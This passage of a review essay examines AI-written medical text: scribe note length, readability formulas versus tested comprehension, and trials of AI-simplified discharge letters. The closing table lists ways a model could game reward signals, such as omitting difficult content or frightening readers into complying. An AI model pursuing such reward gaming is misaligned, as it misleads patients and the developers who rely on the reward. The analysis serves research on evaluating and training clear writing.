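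Digital scribes have a mixed effect on note length. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes*, a review of six studies, reports that the tools consistently reduced documentation time but notes became longer in some cases. *Evaluation of an Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation Platform for Clinicians* (Stults, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found both effects at Sutter Health, a Californian health system. After clinicians began using a scribe, the time they spent on notes fell from 6.2 to 5.3 minutes per appointment, while their progress notes grew from 5,683 to 5,961 characters.

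*Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,344 emergency visits at Stanford. After adjusting for differences between patients and doctors, it found that notes written with an AI scribe were 690 characters shorter and took about 73 seconds less to write during the shift. But doctors chose when to use the scribe, and they used it more often for younger patients with less urgent problems. The adjustment may not have removed all the effects of that choice.

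A longer note may not contain proportionally more information. In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues (2026) observed 535 consultations with 12 Dutch family doctors before and after the doctors started using an AI scribe. The notes' plan section became 57% longer but contained only 18% more distinct items, so it used about a third more words per item. The section for the patient's own account grew by 15%, though the notes recorded 20% fewer symptoms. One doctor said that summarizing the visit was part of how they reasoned about it, and that this could be lost when the tool did it for them.

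Two studies rated the quality of AI-drafted notes on the same 1-to-5 scale. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025), reviewers compared AI notes on 97 visits with notes that physicians had written from the same recordings, without knowing which was which. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (Memon, Brand and colleagues, 2026), one senior clinician compared 18 AI notes with the ordinary notes from the same Australian outpatient visits.

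| Quality | Physicians' notes (Palm and colleagues) | AI notes (Palm and colleagues) | Clinicians' notes (Memon and colleagues) | AI notes (Memon and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4.13 | 3.98 | 4.83 | 4.67 |
| Thorough | 3.80 | 4.22 | 3.94 | 4.56 |
| Organized | 4.01 | 4.19 | 3.89 | 4.67 |
| Succinct | 4.40 | 3.72 | 4.17 | 4.61 |

In both studies, the AI notes scored higher for thoroughness and organization and slightly lower for accuracy. The AI notes were more succinct in one study but not in the other. This difference may be partly because the physicians in the larger study wrote their notes specifically for the comparison, while the Australian clinicians wrote theirs during ordinary work.

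Reviewers in the larger study found invented content in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes, yet they preferred the AI notes by 47% to 39%. Judges in preference training might likewise choose a thorough answer over a more accurate one. However, the preference varied greatly between specialties, and only one physician in each specialty wrote the human notes. Several of the researchers worked for Suki, which makes the scribe.

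The clinician still has to check the draft. In the Australian trial, 47% of the 43 staff who answered a survey had seen the scribe invent content. One doctor who could not remember the whole consultation said double-checking the draft "could take just as long as if you were writing it yourself".

### How far the comparison with AI answers goes

Copied notes and long AI answers both shift effort from the writer to the reader. In a sample of 250 notes from the Seattle hospitals, staff opened each note about 16 times. If copying saves the writer five minutes but makes each of those 16 viewings 19 seconds longer, the hospital as a whole loses time. In Clark and Brennan's terms, the writer has reduced her own effort but not the joint effort. Copying could also save time overall, since some viewings last only a moment and a copied summary may save readers from searching older notes.

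An AI answer to a patient usually has only one reader, so the extra reading doesn't multiply in the same way. But an AI system can add another paragraph with almost no effort, and the patient then has to search through all the headings for the one sentence about her white tablets.

A copied note is old text by a known author. Another clinician can recognize the repeated wording, look up when it first appeared, compare it with the test results or call the author. An AI answer is newly written, so there is no earlier version to compare it with. Its errors are more likely to come from a bad guess about what the patient takes than from a plan that nobody updated. The patient is also less able than a clinician to spot them.

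But she can question the AI system and get a reply within seconds, while the nurse on Tuesday night may have to wait until morning to ask the doctor about the tablet. This helps her only if she notices that something is unclear, which the emergency patients in Engel and colleagues' study seldom did.

The incentives also differ, because clinicians copy text to save time and to meet billing and legal requirements, not to reduce their colleagues' questions. The studies of medical records did not count readers' questions, so they can't show whether text that looks complete leads readers to ask fewer. They are relevant to AI answers in a narrower way, as descriptions of a setting where writers have strong reasons to be complete, few people test what readers understand, and the text has grown longer and more repetitive.

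Copied notes can also affect AI answers directly if a system drafts replies from the patient's record. A system that read Tuesday's note might tell the patient to start her new tablet tomorrow, when she should already be taking it. It would probably reword the outdated instruction, removing the repeated phrasing that might have alerted a clinician checking the draft.

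## Readability scores and what they leave out

Readability formulas would give "Start your new tablet tomorrow" the same score whether a patient read it on the right day or the wrong one. Researchers who study AI-written medical text still rely heavily on these formulas. In *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment*, Grossman and Chen (2026) searched for papers from 2025 in any field that had measured readability automatically, and found 337 that used formulas and nine that used a language model of any kind.

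### The Flesch-Kincaid formula

The Flesch-Kincaid formula is:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

The first fraction is the average number of words in a sentence, and the second is the average number of syllables in a word. The multipliers 0.39 and 11.8 set how much each average counts, and subtracting 15.59 puts the result on the scale of school grades. A score of 8 means the text should suit an eighth-grader, who is 13 or 14 years old.

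Take two instructions, "Stop the pill if you bleed" and "Take the pill if you bleed". Each is one sentence with six words and six syllables, so both get the same score:

0.39 × 6 + 11.8 × 1 − 15.59 = −1.45

A score below zero means the text is about as easy to read as text can be. But the two instructions are opposites, and the second could be dangerous for a patient on a blood thinner.

The formula also averages over the whole text, so one crucial word hardly affects the grade. Suppose the clinic's reply about the blood pressure tablet has 200 words, 20 sentences and 280 syllables, which gives a grade of 4.8. Replacing "antihypertensive" with "tablet" removes four syllables and lowers the grade by 0.24. Splitting two sentences elsewhere lowers it by 0.35, but the patient would still take both tablets.

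The formula does have a connection to comprehension, because its developers, like those of several other formulas, chose the multipliers to fit people's scores on reading comprehension tests (Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues, *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*, 2025). Texts with longer words and sentences tended to be harder to understand. But shortening the sentences of a particular text won't necessarily make it easier to understand. Some texts have long words because their subject is difficult, and the subject remains difficult when the words are shorter.

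Other formulas count different things. The Gunning Fog index uses the share of words with three or more syllables, and Dale-Chall uses the share of words missing from a list of familiar ones. *PlainPairs* (2026), which describes a collection of American medicine labels, cites research in which formulas differed by up to five grades on the same text. It also cites a study of the patient guides for 53 new drugs, in which 77% of the guides met an eighth-grade target by Flesch-Kincaid but only 11% did by the Fog index.

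Whether AI or human writing scores as easier to read can depend on the formula. *Making Knowledge Accessible* (2025) compares biomedical texts simplified by people and by two language models. The models' versions scored as easier on Flesch-Kincaid, at grades 11.5 and 11.8 compared with 12.7 for the human versions. The human versions scored as easier on Dale-Chall, at 9.4 compared with 12.3 and 12.4 for the models'.

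### Rewriting, scoring and rating

In most studies of language models and medical readability, researchers have a model rewrite a leaflet or hospital document in plain language, then compare readability formula scores before and after. Many also ask a few clinicians whether the new version is accurate, complete and easy to understand. Some studies use the formulas as their only measure of understanding. For example, *The Biased Oracle* (2025) uses five readability formulas to assess the "understandability" of AI-written explanations of diagnoses.

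Krenn, Loder and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials*, reviewed 31 studies of models that simplified existing materials for patients. The models generally improved the scores, though they often missed the target grade. Only experts judged whether the simplified texts were understandable, and none of the studies tested them on lay readers. (Researchers have tested readers of AI-written text in other experiments.)

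In *Large Language Models for Generating Patient Education Materials*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 30 studies of materials that models wrote from scratch and noted that patients are rarely involved in such evaluations. In the studies that reported who rated the materials, the raters were usually two to ten researchers or clinicians.

User ratings come from the intended readers, but they measure perceived understanding and don't test what those readers understood. In *Medical Knowledge Simplification for Patients in the Era of LLMs* (2026), a case study on diabetes, users rated the system's answers for ease of understanding, trustworthiness and overall satisfaction.

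### Twenty discharge summaries

Rust, Frings and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries*, used a careful version of the usual design. They took 20 German discharge summaries for heart patients, which hospitals write mainly for other doctors, and had GPT-4o explain each one in simple language. They tried giving the model the whole summary at once and giving it one section at a time. Twelve physicians rated the results, three for each version.

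| Measure | Original | Simplified as a whole | Simplified by section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median length in words | 287 | 381.5 | 866 |
| Median reading ease, German version of Flesch (higher is easier) | 17.7 | 43.0 | 47.8 |
| Median school grade, Vienna formula | 13.9 | 10.4 | 9.9 |
| Ratings that called it correct | – | 85% | 80% |
| Ratings that called it complete | – | 78% | 92% |
| Ratings that called it comprehensible for patients | – | 88% | 97% |

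The version with the best readability scores was three times as long as the original. Some of the physicians worried that the length would be a problem for patients, but neither formula includes a text's total length.

The 97% in the last row means that physicians agreed in 58 of 60 ratings that patients would understand the text, but no patient read the summaries. The physicians could easily have missed gaps because they knew the medicine and had the original summary beside the simplified one. One of them doubted whether a patient without background knowledge would understand technical terms that the model had only translated. Testing the physicians' prediction would require giving the summaries to patients and asking them what was wrong with their heart and which medicines they should take. Rust and colleagues acknowledge that their measures do not establish whether the texts are easier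 for patients, and they recommend testing this directly.

The physicians caught errors that a formula would miss. One summary used "are" instead of "were" when describing two blood vessels as blocked, possibly because the doctors' offices that supplied the summaries had removed dates to protect patients' privacy. In English, that swap would not change the Flesch-Kincaid grade. Some of the summaries simplified as a whole also left out the doses of medicines, which no readability formula penalizes.

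### Comparing formulas with people's judgments

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) compared eight readability formulas with people's ratings of how easy 60 summaries of scientific papers were to read. Flesch-Kincaid, the formula researchers in this field use most, had a correlation of only 0.16 with the ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It accounted for less than 3% of the variation in the ratings. With only 60 summaries, the true correlation could be anywhere from slightly negative to about 0.4. Dale-Chall did best of the formulas, at 0.37. The best of five language models asked to rate the same summaries reached 0.56.

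Flesch-Kincaid can misjudge how hard a text is. It put a medical abstract about the accumulation of "GCDC" in blood serum at tenth grade, probably because the abstract is full of short abbreviations. It put a children's summary about generating electricity from artificial leaves that move in the wind at grade 16.5, beyond a college degree, because the sentences are long and contain words such as "electricity". The formula also ranked a collection of computer science abstracts, written for experts, as the second easiest of ten collections, while the language model ranked it the hardest.

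In *Readability Reconsidered*, Belem, Glenn and colleagues (2025) studied the reasons people give when they judge readability. They analyzed comments on 90 explanations that people had sorted into elementary, high school and graduate level. The most common reason was wording, which readability formulas partly capture. But people also mentioned helpful examples and analogies, and whether the topic belonged to a particular stage of school.

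The team then compared formulas and language models with people's judgments of 897 such explanations, all written by GPT-4. Word count alone predicted the judgments better than any formula (0.46, versus 0.39 for the best formula). People tended to judge longer explanations as more advanced, possibly because GPT-4 wrote more when it aimed at a higher level.

Work from 2026 found more mixed results for language models as judges of readability. Grossman and Chen tested them on 14 collections of text in six languages. With an earlier prompting method, the models did no better on average than the best formula for each collection. Better prompts improved the results. Combining a model's score with a formula's, and giving the model's score more weight when its reported confidence was higher, raised them by about another 0.03 on average. On medical sentences, the best formula reached 0.47, a model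 with the earlier prompts 0.74, and the combination with the improved prompts 0.77.

Thieffry and Martinc (2026), in *Assessing Readability with LLMs*, found that average sentence length alone did better than their best language model on two English collections, while the model did better on a third and on Slovene schoolbooks. The table shows some results from these studies. Its figures are comparable only within a row because the types of correlation differ.

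| Texts | What people had judged or assigned | Best formula or simple measure | Best language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 science summaries (Cachola and colleagues) | Ease of reading | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| 897 explanations by GPT-4 (Belem and colleagues) | School level | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 1,140 medical sentences (Grossman and Chen, earlier prompting) | Language skill needed | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| News articles rewritten for several grades (Thieffry and Martinc) | Grade of each version | 0.95 | 0.79 |
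| Slovene schoolbooks (Thieffry and Martinc) | School grade of the book | 0.44 | 0.75 |

The 0.95 for the news articles is less impressive than it looks because editors had rewritten each article for lower grades partly by shortening its sentences, so sentence length largely reflects their edits. The same problem arises when a hospital tells a language model to write at a sixth-grade level and then checks the result with a formula. The model can meet the target by shortening words and sentences, since the formula measures their length.

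Readability ratings from language models are also less repeatable than scores from formulas. When Thieffry and Martinc ran their chosen model twice on the same 567 documents with different hardware and settings, 11% of its ratings changed. When they included sample texts in the prompt, 23% changed.

All these comparisons use judgments of a text's difficulty or the level someone assigned it, not tests of what readers understood. A reader would probably rate both "Stop the pill if you bleed" and "Take the pill if you bleed" as very easy, and so would a language model that predicted her ratings perfectly.

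Gruteke Klein and colleagues measured reading effort by recording the eye movements of 638 adults as they read news paragraphs in either the original or a simplified version. Simplification reduced reading time by about 12 milliseconds per word for native speakers and about 32 for other readers. Scores from readability formulas, commercial systems and language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, all poorly predicted which paragraphs and sentences had become easier to read. Simple properties of the words, such as how common or predictable they were, were generally better predictors. These results concern reading effort, and a reader can get through a sentence easily and still misunderstand it.

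### A longer note that people remembered better

An older experiment did test what readers took from a text, and its results ran against the formula. Arnott Smith, Hetzel and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Readability*, gave 80 university students and staff two medical texts, a doctor's note on a visit by a heart patient and a description of a diabetes trial. Each participant saw both texts in one of four forms:

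- the original
- the original with dictionary definitions of difficult words, which appeared when the reader pointed at them
- the original with definitions that a nurse practitioner had adapted to the context
- a version rewritten for coherence, meaning that its ideas connected clearly with one another and with what a lay reader was likely to know

For the coherent visit note, the nurse practitioner grouped the patient's problems under heart, diabetes and breathing, and explained what each medicine was for and whether each test result was normal.

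Ten minutes after reading each text, participants wrote down what they remembered, as if for someone who had never seen it. The researchers counted how many ideas from the original text appeared in each account. Participants received no credit for recalling explanations that had been added to the coherent version.

| Text | Words | Flesch-Kincaid grade | Median number of ideas recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
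| Visit note, original | 326 | 9.5 | 17.5 |
| Visit note, coherent | 1,219 | 11.3 | 25.5 |
| Trial description, original | 108 | 14.1 | 8.5 |
| Trial description, coherent | 394 | 13.8 | 10.5 |

The coherent visit note was nearly four times as long as the original and almost two grades harder by the formula, yet people remembered more of it. The difference in recall was statistically significant when the researchers compared the coherent version with the original and dictionary versions combined, which had a median of 19 (p = 0.04). The original's lower grade was misleading because the note consisted largely of fragments such as "JVP is flat", which are short but mean little to someone who doesn't know that JVP is a pressure in the neck veins.

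The trial description also grew almost fourfold, but recall barely improved, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Longer text with more explanation therefore doesn't guarantee better recall. Neither type of definition produced a significant improvement for either text, which suggests that explaining individual words is not enough when readers can't see how the ideas fit together.

The evidence that coherence helps readers is modest. Answers to questions about the visit note improved only slightly, and the number of errors did not fall. Only half the participants contributed to those two measures, so the experiment could have missed an effect. Recall is only one part of comprehension, since a patient may remember a sentence about her tablets without knowing what to do. Most participants were college graduates, and none were reading about their own health. Even so, the experiment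 shows that a text can become longer and score as harder to read while readers remember more from it.

### What the scores are good for

Readability formulas are easy to apply, transparent and consistent, which makes them useful for finding text that may be far too hard. *PlainPairs* describes a review of all 40 medication guides that American patients could receive in 2006. The guides averaged an eleventh- to twelfth-grade reading level, and none met the recommended sixth- to eighth-grade level. Those scores are enough to justify reviewing the guides, even without a comprehension test.

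Formulas can disagree by several grades, so a text one grade above the target on one formula may not need rewriting. A text far above the target on several formulas probably does, although the children's summary about wind power shows that a text can score very high without needing changes. For plain-language summaries, Cachola and colleagues recommend the Dale-Chall and Coleman-Liau formulas together with ratings from a language model, and advise against Flesch-Kincaid.

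Scoring each sentence separately can reveal problems that an average hides. "This medicine replaces your current antihypertensive" scores at grade level 18.2, even if the reply around it averages below fifth grade. A clinic could use that score to find the sentence, then rewrite it as "Stop taking your old white tablets". Someone would still need to check that the white tablets are the right ones to stop.

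## What readers of AI-written text understand when tested

Several research teams have tested how well people understand AI-simplified text. In most of these studies, readers of the simplified version did better than readers of the original. This is the best evidence against the idea that AI-written text reduces readers' understanding, but its strength depends on what the tests required, what they left out and who took them.

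### Four levels of test

A test for the patient with the new blood pressure tablet could ask her to do any of four things:

- **Recognize:** pick "Stop taking the white tablets" from a list of options.
- **Recall:** write down what the message said about her medicines once it is out of sight.
- **Explain:** say in her own words what changes and why.
- **Apply:** lay out the tablets she will take tomorrow morning.

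A patient whose new medicine replaces her white tablets could pass a multiple-choice or recall test and still take both medicines. In the multiple-choice test, one of the options could give her the idea that she might have to stop the white tablets, which the message failed to get across. Someone who knows nothing can also guess, and will get one in five questions right on average if there are five options. In a recall test, she could write that the new medicine "replaces my current antihypertensive" and get full marks without knowing what "antihypertensive" refers to. Asking her to explain or apply the message is more likely to expose the mistake, but her answers take longer to score.

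In an open-book test, readers can look back at the text, as patients can at home. This makes the test closer to ordinary use, but it also means the test partly measures how well people find a sentence. None of the studies below recorded what readers did with their medicines.

### Google's multiple-choice study

The largest study tested recognition with multiple-choice questions. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues at Google randomly assigned 4,563 people to read original excerpts, simplified excerpts, or both together. The 31 excerpts came from six areas, including biomedical papers, contracts and personal finance. After each excerpt, participants answered two questions with five options each. The study excluded people with a background in the area they would be tested on.

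When participants could see the text while answering, those who read the original answered 44.3% of the questions correctly, and those who read the simplified version answered 48.2%. Scores fell by up to 9 points when participants couldn't look back at the text, but the simplified version's 3.9-point advantage stayed about the same. Participants also found the task easier with the simplified version, by 0.33 points on a five-point scale.

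Most of the benefit came from the hardest material. Accuracy rose by 14.6 points on the biomedical papers, compared with 5.5 on finance, 3.8 on aerospace and computing, and 3.5 on law. One biomedical passage described a lung disease involving "diffuse interstitial fibrosis", which the simplified version explained as widespread scarring of the lung tissue. The share of correct answers to a question about what happens to the lungs rose by 38 points.

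Given an overall gain of only 3.9 points, these figures imply that accuracy in the other two areas, biology and literature, fell by roughly 2 points on average, a drop small enough to be chance. Yet readers became significantly more confident in their answers in both areas. Guidroz and colleagues conclude that confidence is not a good proxy for comprehension.

The researchers wrote the questions without seeing the simplified versions. This is an important strength of the design, because readers of a simplified version would tend to get a question wrong if the model had dropped the fact needed to answer it. Those readers did worse on some questions, but the study could not establish whether the model had distorted the text or the difference was random.

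The scores were probably low partly because the participants were paid survey takers with no particular wish to understand the passages. The team had tried free-text answers in a pilot, but many were too short to score. Random assignment keeps the comparison fair, though motivated readers might gain more or less than these participants did.

### Hospital letters explained in readers' own words

Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients’ Medical Comprehension*, set a harder test. Their 48 participants were standardized patients, people trained to play patients for medical teaching. Each took on one of three cases (high blood pressure, diabetes or diabetic kidney disease) and read both the hospital's discharge letter and a version GPT-4 had rewritten for patients. Half read the GPT-4 version first. After each letter, participants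 answered open questions in their own words, with the letter still in view.

Four physicians had listed 24 key points for each case, such as changes to medicines, warning signs and appointments. Two clinicians, who were not told which letter each person had read, then judged whether each answer stated a point fully, partly or not at all.

Participants fully stated 45.7% of the key points after reading the AI letter and 38.5% after the original. They missed 24.3% with the AI letter and 34.8% with the original, and stated the rest in part. The gain depended on the subject:

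| Key points about | Fully stated, original letter | Fully stated, AI letter |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 50.8% | 66.9% |
| Appointments and other follow-up tasks | 39.2% | 49.4% |
| Lifestyle and managing the disease | 39.7% | 42.6% |
| Preventing complications | 26.7% | 29.9% |

The result for medicines is the most encouraging for someone like the blood pressure patient. The original letters listed medicines in a condensed table, while GPT-4 wrote out what had changed and what each medicine was for.

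The researchers also divided the key points into two levels from Bloom's taxonomy, a standard ranking of learning tasks. "Remember" points required participants to find and report a fact, and "Understand" points required them to interpret or connect information. With the AI letter, participants fully stated 51.0% of the Remember points and 40.2% of the Understand points. The letter helped by a similar amount at both levels, so the gap between them remained. Even with the AI letter, at least half of the participants missed each of six points. Five of those six were Understand points, such as linking the symptoms of low blood sugar to the right response.

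Participants rarely wrote anything medically wrong after reading either letter, so the letters differed mainly in how much people missed. Holderried and colleagues caution that scoring answers against a fixed list may overlook misconceptions. For example, a participant who correctly reported the new tablet but silently assumed she should keep taking the old one might lose a point without anyone recording an error.

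### Key points the AI letter left out

The published percentages cover 67 of the 72 key points the physicians had listed. GPT-4 left out the other five when it rewrote the letters, and the researchers excluded them for both versions. That makes sense for comparing how clearly two texts convey the same facts, but patients who receive only the AI version don't get the omitted points.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the five points count as missed for everyone who read the AI letter. The share of key points fully stated then falls to

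45.7% × 67 / 72 = 42.5%

If people who read the original letter stated the five points as often as the other points, their figure stays at 38.5% and the gain shrinks from about seven percentage points to four. On the same assumptions, the share of points missed with the AI letter rises from 24.3% to 29.6%, compared with 34.8% with the original.

This is an illustration, not a reanalysis of the data. It assumes that each of the five points would have received an average number of ratings, and that readers of the original did neither better nor worse on them than on the rest. The second assumption matters more:

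| How the five points count | Original letter | AI letter | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded, as published | 38.5% | 45.7% | 7.2 |
| Readers of the original fully state none of them | 35.8% | 42.5% | 6.7 |
| They fully state 38.5% of them | 38.5% | 42.5% | 4.0 |
| They fully state all of them | 42.8% | 42.5% | −0.3 |

The gain would disappear only if nearly everyone who read the original had stated the five points in full, which is unlikely given how they did on the other points. Holderried and colleagues also ran their statistical analysis with all 72 points and report that the overall pattern did not change. The omissions therefore probably reduce the benefit but do not eliminate it.

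An average also gives every key point equal weight. A letter that explains ten things better but omits the instruction to stop a medicine could raise a patient's score and still harm her.

### Two studies with an Italian letter

*Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* (Bert, Rosset and colleagues, 2026) found larger gains with a single fictional discharge letter about chronic lung disease. The Turin researchers gave either the original or GPT-4's rewrite to 341 adults recruited through social media, and slightly different versions to 791 medical and nursing students. Questions covered the diagnosis, treatment, tests and follow-up.

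| Readers | Maximum score | Median, original letter | Median, AI letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults recruited online | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Medical and nursing students | 6 | 3 | 4 |

The only item that did not improve in either group was the date of the follow-up appointment, probably because the original already gave it clearly. Among the online adults, people with no healthcare background had a median score of 1 with the original and 3.5 with the AI letter, which was about the same as healthcare workers who had read the original. A readability formula for Italian did not reflect the improvement and rated the AI letter given to the online adults as very slightly harder.

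The researchers assigned the letters by whether a person's age was odd or even, not at random. That should have little to do with how well someone reads, and the groups were similar except that more people in the online AI group had a healthcare background. Adjusting for that and other differences left a gap of about 1.4 points out of 5.

Missing scores are a more serious weakness. About a quarter of the online participants never finished the comprehension section. The dropout rate was almost the same for both letters, but the advantage would vanish in the most extreme and very unlikely case, where every missing reader of the AI letter would have scored 0 and every missing reader of the original would have scored 5. The people who scored the open answers also knew which letter each participant had read, which could have inflated the difference.

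### Perceived understanding without a test

*Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations* (Seo, Yook and colleagues, 2026) provides a different kind of evidence. It reports two randomized experiments on explanations of digital therapeutics, which are software programs that treat a health condition. In these experiments, 1,000 Koreans read either a manufacturer's explanation of such a program or GPT-4o's simplified version. Half had symptoms of insomnia and read about a program for that, and half were smokers who read about one for nicotine dependence.

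Participants rated their understanding of the program from 0 to 4 before and after reading. In the insomnia experiment, the average rose from 1.29 to 1.61 with the simplified text and from 1.34 to 1.38 with the original. The smokers' ratings followed a similar pattern. Participants answered no factual questions about either program, so the results measure only how well they thought they understood it.

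The simplified versions also had bold type and clear paragraphs, while the originals were plain text. Some of the gain may therefore have come from the layout.

*Large Language Models in Radiologist–Patient Communication* reviews 28 studies of AI-written scan summaries for patients and describes the benefits as higher ratings for clarity and greater confidence reported by patients.

### Compared with plain language written by people

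The Google, Tübingen and Turin studies compared AI text with originals that were hard to read, and two of the three used letters written largely for other doctors. It is easier for AI text to improve on such originals than to match what a person writes for lay readers, and results are mixed when AI text is compared with that kind of writing.

In *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had 150 people without medical training, recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, read summaries of 50 biomedical papers. The summaries were written either by people or by GPT-4 under one of six sets of instructions. Readers rated the two kinds similarly for simplicity and coherence, and readability formulas scored GPT-4's as easier. But readers answered significantly more multiple-choice questions correctly after reading the human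 summaries. When readers wrote down what they remembered, their recall did not differ significantly between the two kinds.

This is the clearest case in which AI text looked as good as the alternative but left readers understanding less, though the study has some weaknesses. Another language model wrote the questions, and the method description doesn't specify which text it used. If it used the human summaries, the questions would have favored those summaries. The main comparison also included people who had failed an attention check, although the researchers report similar patterns without them.

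A later trial found no difference in comprehension between AI-assisted and human-written summaries. *Comparison of AI-assisted and human-generated plain language summaries for Cochrane reviews* (Devane, Pope and colleagues, 2026) tested summaries of reviews from Cochrane, an organization that evaluates medical evidence. Participants were randomly assigned to read three summaries that ChatGPT had helped to write or three that people had written. Among the 453 participants analyzed, comprehension scores were 88.9% for the AI-assisted summaries and 89.0% for the others. The uncertainty was about 2 points in either direction.

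People had checked the AI-assisted summaries and corrected errors in the numbers before the trial, whereas Guo and colleagues used GPT-4's text without editing it. That may explain the different results, but the trial also used a later version of ChatGPT and different questions. Scores near 90% also leave less room for a better text to raise them.

*ReLay*, the study in which 50 people could discuss research summaries with a chatbot, found a modest advantage for AI. Participants averaged 9.03 after reading Cochrane's own summaries and 9.83 after asking a chatbot at least three questions and then reading a summary that GPT-5.2 had tailored to those questions. Twenty-seven did better with the tailored summaries and 13 did worse.

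The experiment can't separate the effect of tailoring from that of asking questions. Everyone read the human summaries first, so practice could also have helped. Even so, readers scored better in the arrangement that required them to ask more. Their ratings of quality were essentially uncorrelated with their scores in either condition. Guo and colleagues, however, found a small positive association between ratings and scores, so ratings may carry some information about individual readers even when they don't distinguish a better text from a worse one.

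In a separate automated check, the share of GPT-5.2's added explanations that matched published research fell from 64% in untailored summaries to 51% in summaries written for a particular reader's profile. A comprehension test would not necessarily reveal this drop, because a reader can understand an explanation that is incorrect.

### Tests with real patients

Online volunteers, paid survey takers, actors and students differ from patients who have just come home from hospital. Those patients may be ill, tired or frightened, and Holderried and colleagues expect they would understand less of both letters than the actors did.

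A German trial published in September 2026 partly filled this gap. Stephan, Schumacher and colleagues (2026), in *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification*, recruited 576 patients at an oral and facial surgery clinic in Mainz. They randomly assigned each patient one of five sample reports, in either its original form or a version simplified by ChatGPT, and asked multiple-choice questions about it.

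| Report | Correct answers, original | Correct answers, simplified |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical report | 75.2% | 92.9% |
| Discharge summary | 61.8% | 88.7% |
| CT scan | 68.8% | 87.9% |
| MRI scan | 53.7% | 80.3% |
| Pathology report | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Averaged over the five reports, the share of correct answers was 62.2% with the original text and 82.2% with the simplified text, a much larger gain than in Google's study. The difference for the pathology report could be due to chance. About a quarter of the participants did not complete the questions, and slightly more of them had been given the original text than the simplified one. If they gave up because the text was too hard, the trial may understate the benefit of simplification.

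The team had ChatGPT simplify each report ten times and checked every version against a list of the original's contents. They found nothing missing and picked one version of each report for the trial. The results therefore apply to text that somebody had checked. They also rest on one example of each type of report, and none of the patients was reading their own report, which would give them more reason to concentrate and to be upset.

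Riemenschneider, Rettich and colleagues (2025) tested letters about patients' own care in *Evaluating the impact of easy-to-understand patient letters after discharge*. In Dresden, 363 heart patients received a plain-language letter in addition to the usual discharge letter, and 375 received only the usual one. Two-thirds of the patients were over 65. Patients who received the extra letter scored higher on health literacy (11.3 out of 16, compared with 10.5), and about 90% of them called the letter comprehensible.

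The software in that trial assembled prewritten passages according to the hospital's codes for diagnoses and procedures, rather than using a language model. The health literacy score came from patients' own reports of how easy they found it to deal with health information, and nobody tested whether they had understood their letters.

### Readers with low health literacy

These studies included few of the people who might need simpler text most. Google's team accepted only people who used English as a primary language, and two-thirds of participants were extremely confident in their English. Devane and colleagues required readers to rate their own English at least 7 out of 10. Among the actors in the Tübingen study whose education was known, 63% had a university degree. The Mainz team recorded neither education nor health literacy.

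The Turin study of online adults is the most relevant evidence because it measured health literacy with a short questionnaire. Adults with sufficient health literacy scored higher than those with inadequate literacy on both the original letter and the AI letter. People with degrees did better than the least educated with the AI letter, but education made no clear difference with the original, perhaps because almost everyone without medical experience found it hard. A simpler letter might therefore help most people but help educated readers more. But people whose first language was not Italian did clearly worse with the original, and this disadvantage was weaker with the AI letter.

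*Why We Need Patients and Community at the Center*, a commentary on the Tübingen study, notes that GPT-4's letters were easier to read than the originals but still difficult for most people. No published trial appears to have given people with low health literacy an AI-written letter about their own care and then tested what they understood.

Most of these studies also used old models. The Turin letters were generated in 2023 with a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI has since retired, and the Mainz reports date from late 2024. Current models may leave out less and explain more.

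### What the texts were written to do

These studies tested simplified texts, not texts optimized to reduce follow-up questions. In Turin, the researchers told GPT-4 to use simpler language and explicit explanations while keeping the clinical content. The Mainz team asked for text that a child of 11 or 12 could read, with nothing left out. Google's system revised its own instructions 824 times to raise a score that increased with readability and fell when information was lost, invented or distorted. The studies show that a model can make a difficult document easier to understand when that is the goal. A system optimized to get fewer follow-up questions would not be penalized for leaving things out unless someone added that penalty.

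The Turin questionnaire came closest to addressing follow-up questions. Participants rated, from 1 to 5, whether they could follow the instructions after discharge "without seeking further explanation". Among the online adults, the median was 4 with the AI letter and 2 with the original. If patients acted on those ratings, they would ask fewer questions after reading the AI letter, on average because they understood it better. But at least a quarter of the people who read the AI letter scored 2 or less out of 5 on the comprehension questions. The published results do not show how many of them also felt they needed no further explanation.

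## How to reward answers that readers understand

To train a model to write clearer medicine messages, a developer needs a score for how well patients understand them. Six kinds of score are available, and the ones that track understanding most closely generally cost the most to collect.

| Reward | What it measures | Main cost | How a model could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Whether a judge likes the answer or thinks it correct | A few minutes of the judge's time | Sound more convincing |
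| Readability score | Length of words and sentences | Almost nothing | Leave out the difficult content |
| Simulated reader | Questions another model can answer from the text | Computing time | Write for that model's habits |
| Human reader | Questions people can answer after reading | Payment and waiting | Cover only what the test asks |
| Teach-back | What readers can explain in their own words | Readers' time, plus scoring | Give readers a phrase to repeat |
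| Later action | What readers do | Weeks of waiting and access to records | Frighten readers into complying |

### Approval

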